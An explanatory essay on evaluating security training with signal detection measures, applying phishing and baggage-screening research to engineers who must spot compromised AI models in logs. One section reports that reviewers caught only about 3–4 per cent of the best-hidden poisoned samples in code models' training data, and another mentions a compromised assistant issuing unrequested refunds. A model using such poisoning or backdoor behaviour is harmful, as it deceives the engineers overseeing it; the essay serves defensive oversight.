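Some of the best evidence about security training concerns phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023. All employees had to take a security course every year. Those who had completed it within the past month clicked on the links in the emails about as often as those who were overdue.

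Even the overdue staff had taken the course before, so this comparison can't rule out a permanent benefit. Such a benefit seems unlikely, though, because in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, quiz scores rose after training and fell back within four or five months.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A better test gives people cases they haven't seen and counts their right and wrong answers separately for compromised and ordinary systems. The four possible outcomes are known in signal detection theory as hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies them to airport screeners, who must decide whether a bag is harmless.

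| | Engineer answers "compromised" | Engineer answers "ordinary" |
|---|---|---|
| **Compromised system** | Hit | Miss |
| **Ordinary failure** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of compromised cases that people call compromised. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases that they call compromised. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

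d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that every case arouses some level of suspicion. The levels for ordinary cases form one bell curve, and those for compromised cases form another with the same spread but a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. When d′ is 0, people can't tell the two kinds of case apart.

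Response bias describes how much suspicion a person needs before answering "compromised":

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A positive c means that the person leans towards "ordinary", and a negative c means that they lean towards "compromised".

### When staff only become more suspicious

Suppose the courier firm tests its engineers on 30 compromised and 90 ordinary cases before a course, and on an equally difficult set afterwards.

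| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 12 of 30 (40%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| False alarms | 9 of 90 (10%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| z(hit rate) | −0.25 | 0.52 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.28 | −0.52 |
| **Sensitivity, d′** | **1.03** | **1.05** |
| **Response bias, c** | **0.77** | **0.00** |
| Correct answers | 93 of 120 (78%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |

Detection rose from 40 to 70 per cent after the course, but false alarms tripled and sensitivity (d′) stayed near 1.0. The engineers now label more cases as compromised, but they are no better at telling compromised cases from clean ones. A trainer who reported only the hits would miss this. If the course had raised d′ to 1.5, the engineers could have found about 18 of the 30 compromises with the same nine false alarms as before the course.

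The share of correct answers is a poor substitute for d′. It fell by eight points here, although sensitivity did not.

A firm may still want its staff to be more suspicious, especially around an assistant that can pay out money. A short email telling them to escalate more often would probably be enough. But if 1 report in 1,000 is due to compromise, staff would find 30 more compromises in every 100,000 reports and raise about 20,000 more false alarms.

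Even 120 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. If the answers are independent, each value of d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, and the difference between the two values has a standard error of about 0.4. The true change in d′ could be anywhere from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 0.8. The shift in bias is much clearer, at nearly four times its standard error.

Scores for one person are even less reliable. In the half-day session, a trainee who catches all three compromised files and raises no false alarms has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, which makes d′ infinite. A common correction replaces these rates with 1 − 1/(2N) and 1/(2N), where N is the number of compromised files for the hit rate and the number of clean files for the false-alarm rate. This gives a d′ of 2.6, which one miss and one false alarm would reduce to 1.7. A trainer should therefore pool the answers of many trainees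 and avoid ranking individuals.

### Speed and calibration

Time to escalation matters as well as recognition, because an engineer who takes three days to recognise a compromise lets it run for that long. It is measured from when the first evidence appears in a log or complaint to when the right person receives a usable record. An alert without the full input shouldn't count as a usable record.

Measurements of how quickly staff escalate should include the cases that nobody escalates. Suppose the firm runs ten drills, and staff report six of them after 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 60 minutes. The average for those six is 23 minutes. If training then leads staff to report two more after three hours each, the average rises to 63 minutes, although the team has improved. The median across all ten drills, with unreported drills counted as the slowest, is 45 minutes both times. The firm could report that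 median together with the number of drills that staff caught. It should also check the false alarms, because staff who escalate everything will also report drills quickly.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often they are right. If trainees put the chance of compromise at 90 per cent for each of ten files and only six are compromised, they are overconfident. The Brier score measures the error as the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a compromised case and 0 for an ordinary one, so lower scores are better. The trainees would score 0.33 on those ten files, compared with 0.24 if they had said 60 per cent for each.

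Calibration doesn't show whether a trainee can tell compromised files from ordinary ones. Three of the twelve files in the half-day session are compromised, so a trainee who writes 25 per cent for every file is perfectly calibrated. Trainers can use the same written probabilities to calculate an AUROC, the chance that a trainee ranks a random compromised case above a random ordinary one. A d′ of 1.0 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76.

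Technical staff need to be tested as much as anyone else. *Quantifying Susceptibility to Spear Phishing in a High School Environment* (2020) tested 57 students and staff on phishing emails aimed at particular people and found they were overconfident regardless of their technical background.

### Why people miss rare targets

A quarter of the cases in the courier firm's test are compromised. At work the share is far smaller, and in many experiments people have missed more targets when targets were rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 observers to look for tools among other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 image in 100 did.

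Training does not remove the prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reported it in screeners who worked through five sets of luggage images. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners did better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

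Extremely rare targets are harder still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of trials from a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. When those 30 appeared, players found them only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This matters for model logs because there are so many kinds of compromise that an engineer who sees several attacks over a career may meet each kind only once.

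*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Response bias shifted towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity changed by only 0.13, which chance could explain. People could still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but wanted more evidence before they reported one. The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because they lacked the data.

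Feedback made the shift larger. When an experimenter confirms after each trial that there was no target, people learn how rare targets are. Without feedback, the bias sometimes moves the other way. In experiments where people classified items one at a time, they widened their definition of a category as examples of it became scarcer. An engineer who handles odd answers for months without learning their causes could therefore begin to mistake ordinary failures for attacks. Hearing "false alarm" after every report, on the other hand, may lead an engineer to stop reporting. Firms need to check for both over-reporting and under-reporting.

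Inattention also contributes to missed signs. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets on either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. If inattention causes most misses, teaching more warning signs will do little for someone in their fourth hour of reading logs. Shorter shifts or an automatic alarm might help more.

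### Rare attacks in email

Reading email is more like reading logs than examining X-rays is, but the evidence from email is weaker. Sawyer and Hancock gave each participant 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks, and found that attacks were most likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. The security company Kaspersky notes that only 33 students took part. If the three groups were equal in size, the 1 per cent result comes from 11 people who each received three attacks.

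In *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding with real emails and a larger set of messages. Sensitivity, response bias and miss rates did not differ significantly between groups for whom 1, 3, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails were phishing. Wei did not account for how well participants knew English, which may have obscured a difference. It is still uncertain how strongly rarity affects people's judgement of written material.

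The share of attacks in a training set has a clearer effect. Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024), in *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, trained 593 people on 40 emails each, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were phishing. The share made no significant difference to the change in d′, but it strongly affected bias. People who had seen more phishing in training were more willing to call an email phishing afterwards. Confidence rose after training with 50 or 75 per cent phishing and fell after training with 25 per cent. Deducting a point for each wrong answer had no significant effect.

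The courier firm's hypothetical result has the same pattern. A course made up mostly of attacks could raise the hit rate and engineers' confidence without improving their skill. Nine of the twelve files in the half-day session are ordinary, which matches the 25 per cent condition, where bias changed only slightly.

### Planted threat images

Airports in many countries add fictitious weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, called Threat Image Projection. When a screener reports the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was artificial. Managers use the results to train screeners and monitor their performance, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

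Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10 per cent of 250 ordinary trials. In one block, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either scattered among the ordinary ones or grouped in the middle. The students found more of the ordinary targets with either arrangement, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent.

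The benefit was narrow, and when people searched for both Ts and Os, it depended on how often each letter appeared in the planted trials. Eye tracking suggested that planted Ts drew people's eyes towards things that looked like Ts, but didn't make people inspect more of the display. A later experiment indicated that the planted trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

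Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the rarity effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

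A firm could plant invented reports in its engineers' queue, as long as it waits until someone has judged a report before revealing that it was invented. The causes and symptoms in these reports need to vary, because reports that always involve unrequested refunds would probably teach engineers to notice refunds and little else.

Making compromise seem common would also take many planted reports. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, planted trials raised the share of targets from 10 to 25 per cent. A firm that receives 1,000 reports a year, one of them due to compromise, would have to plant about 110 to reach even 10 per cent. It could plant a handful to check whether people are paying attention, but it shouldn't expect so few to make compromise seem common. Asking a second engineer to review reports about the most dangerous systems may be a better use of the time.

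### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues' 2025 trial is useful because it had a comparison group, which much of the earlier research on phishing training lacked. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned its employees to five groups of about 3,950 and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page. The pages were either static or interactive, and either general or about that email. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

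Training reduced the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between emails:

| Subject of the simulated email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

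A company that sent the vacation email before a course and the password email afterwards could report a fall from 30.8 to 1.8 per cent even if nobody learned anything. A comparison group that received the same two emails would reveal the mistake.

Staff completed only 24 per cent of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive session had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one and didn't finish it. Each additional static session completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing. Neither result proves that the training material caused the difference, because people chose whether to finish, and only those who kept failing could complete several sessions.

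The design also missed many people who needed help, because only those who clicked on a deceptive email received training. About 10 per cent of staff clicked in the first month, but 56 per cent had clicked at least once by the eighth, so many who avoided an early email fell for a later one.

Ho and colleagues counted clicks on phishing emails, so their main result concerns attacks that people failed to spot. A 1.7-point improvement could come from better judgement or from ignoring more emails of every kind, including genuine ones. They review an earlier experiment by Lain and colleagues that suggests the second explanation is plausible. In that experiment, people who received training did no better than people who were only warned about the consequences of failing again.

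Longer courses can improve sensitivity itself, at least for a while. *When Awareness Fades and There Is No Support* (Berens, 2024) measured d′ after a workshop of three to four hours, with 409 employees in the analysis. The gain disappeared between the fourth and sixth months. A video, a leaflet and an interactive example each restored it, and the improvement remained at twelve months. A short text poster did not restore it. The participants had come to a workshop with exercises, whereas most of the hospital staff closed a web page within seconds.

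### Can people see poisoned code?

Reviewing code for sabotage is closer to an AI engineer's job. Two studies tested whether people could spot poisoned samples in code models' training data, which is a different task from reviewing code a model has written.

| Study | Hardest samples to see | Cruder samples |
|---|---|---|
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* | 4.45% found | 88.89% and 100% found |
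| *SABER* | 3.17% found | 85.71% and 100% found |

The reviewers in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) were software developers, and those in *SABER* (2024) were three graduate students who knew Python well. The researchers had explained data poisoning and backdoors to the students beforehand, but not the particular methods they would see. This general introduction was evidently not enough for the students to spot the best-hidden samples. The groups were small, but the gap between about 4 per cent and nearly 90 per cent is too large for that to explain.

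The unnatural look of the cruder samples helped the reviewers. A course that used only such samples could therefore produce excellent scores while teaching engineers nothing about a careful attacker. It might also persuade them that reading the training data is an adequate check. They would do better to learn when reading won't help and, in those cases, to compare the model's behaviour with and without a suspected trigger.

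### What carries over to model logs

None of these experiments trained AI engineers on compromised models, so the evidence for such training is indirect. That evidence probably applies best to the start of an investigation, when someone skims a long queue of complaints to decide which deserve attention. Like a baggage screener, that person sees mostly harmless items and has little time for each.

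In the later steps, an engineer can repeat the request, try a clean copy and check who changed a file, whereas a screener decides within seconds from one image. These tests give the engineer new evidence, which may make up for a poor first impression. Rarity could also do more harm here than in a laboratory, because engineers who expect every report to be innocent may not run the next test. They would then have less evidence than a more suspicious colleague, and their sensitivity could fall along with their willingness to report.

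Engineers also can't be shown what the next backdoor will look like, as screeners can with a gun. Learning what is normal may help. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned what ordinary items look like in X-ray images, and their sensitivity improved across four experiments. Engineers could similarly study how an uncompromised model behaves, including its hallucinations, serving faults and quirks, so that they notice anything different. That research did not test whether this works for logs, but trying it would take little effort.

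### A fair evaluation

The courier firm could randomly assign people to either its half-day course or a one-page reminder to report odd behaviour, with a promise that everyone will eventually get the course. If the comparison group received nothing, the firm would learn only whether the course was better than nothing.

| When | Trained group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Judges 12 unseen cases | Judges 12 unseen cases |
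| Week 1 | Takes the course | Receives the reminder |
| Week 2 | Judges 12 new cases | Judges 12 new cases |
| Month 6 | Judges 12 new cases | Judges 12 new cases, then takes the course |
| Throughout | Unannounced drills | The same drills |

The firm should choose its main measure before the evaluation starts, such as the difference in d′ at six months. Otherwise someone could later report whichever of hits, speed and confidence improved. Berens's workshop had lost its effect before six months, so testing then also shows whether the gain from this training lasts longer. If the gain has gone, the firm can give half the trained group a refresher and test them again.

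The cases must be new to everyone, and people who did not write the course should prepare at least some of them. Both groups should judge the same cases at each stage, so that neither looks better because it got an easier set. If colleagues share an office, the firm may have to assign whole teams to one group or the other, because trained people will talk about what they learned. Assigning whole teams requires more participants, since members of a team tend to give similar answers.

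If untrained engineers have a d′ of 1.0 and training raises it to 1.5, their hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would rise from 39 to 59 per cent. To detect this increase in d′ with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, each group has to make about 150 judgements of compromised cases and 460 of ordinary ones. If everyone judges three compromised and nine ordinary cases, each group needs about 51 people. The calculation assumes independent answers, so the real number is somewhat higher.

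If 51 people all judged the same three compromised files, there would be enough answers, but the result might depend on one badly written file. A safer test uses 30 compromised and 90 ordinary files, divided into ten sets of twelve, and gives each set to equal numbers of people from both groups.

With 20 people in each group, the firm could reliably detect an increase in d′ only if it were about 0.8 or more, which is a lot to expect from half a day of training. Smaller firms could pool their results if they use the same cases. A firm that only wants to know its hit rate to within about 10 percentage points needs 80 to 100 judgements of compromised cases, again assuming the judgements are independent. The 21 hits out of 30 in the worked example are compatible with a true rate between 52 and 83 per cent.

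Drills are the only part of this evaluation that staff don't know is a test, but they are too rare to give a precise detection rate. If a firm runs four in a year and staff notice three, the true rate could be almost anything above 19 per cent. A single missed drill can still be worth investigating, because the firm can find out whether the model's odd answer reached a person, whether somebody saw it and dismissed it, or whether an engineer reported it to an inbox nobody reads.
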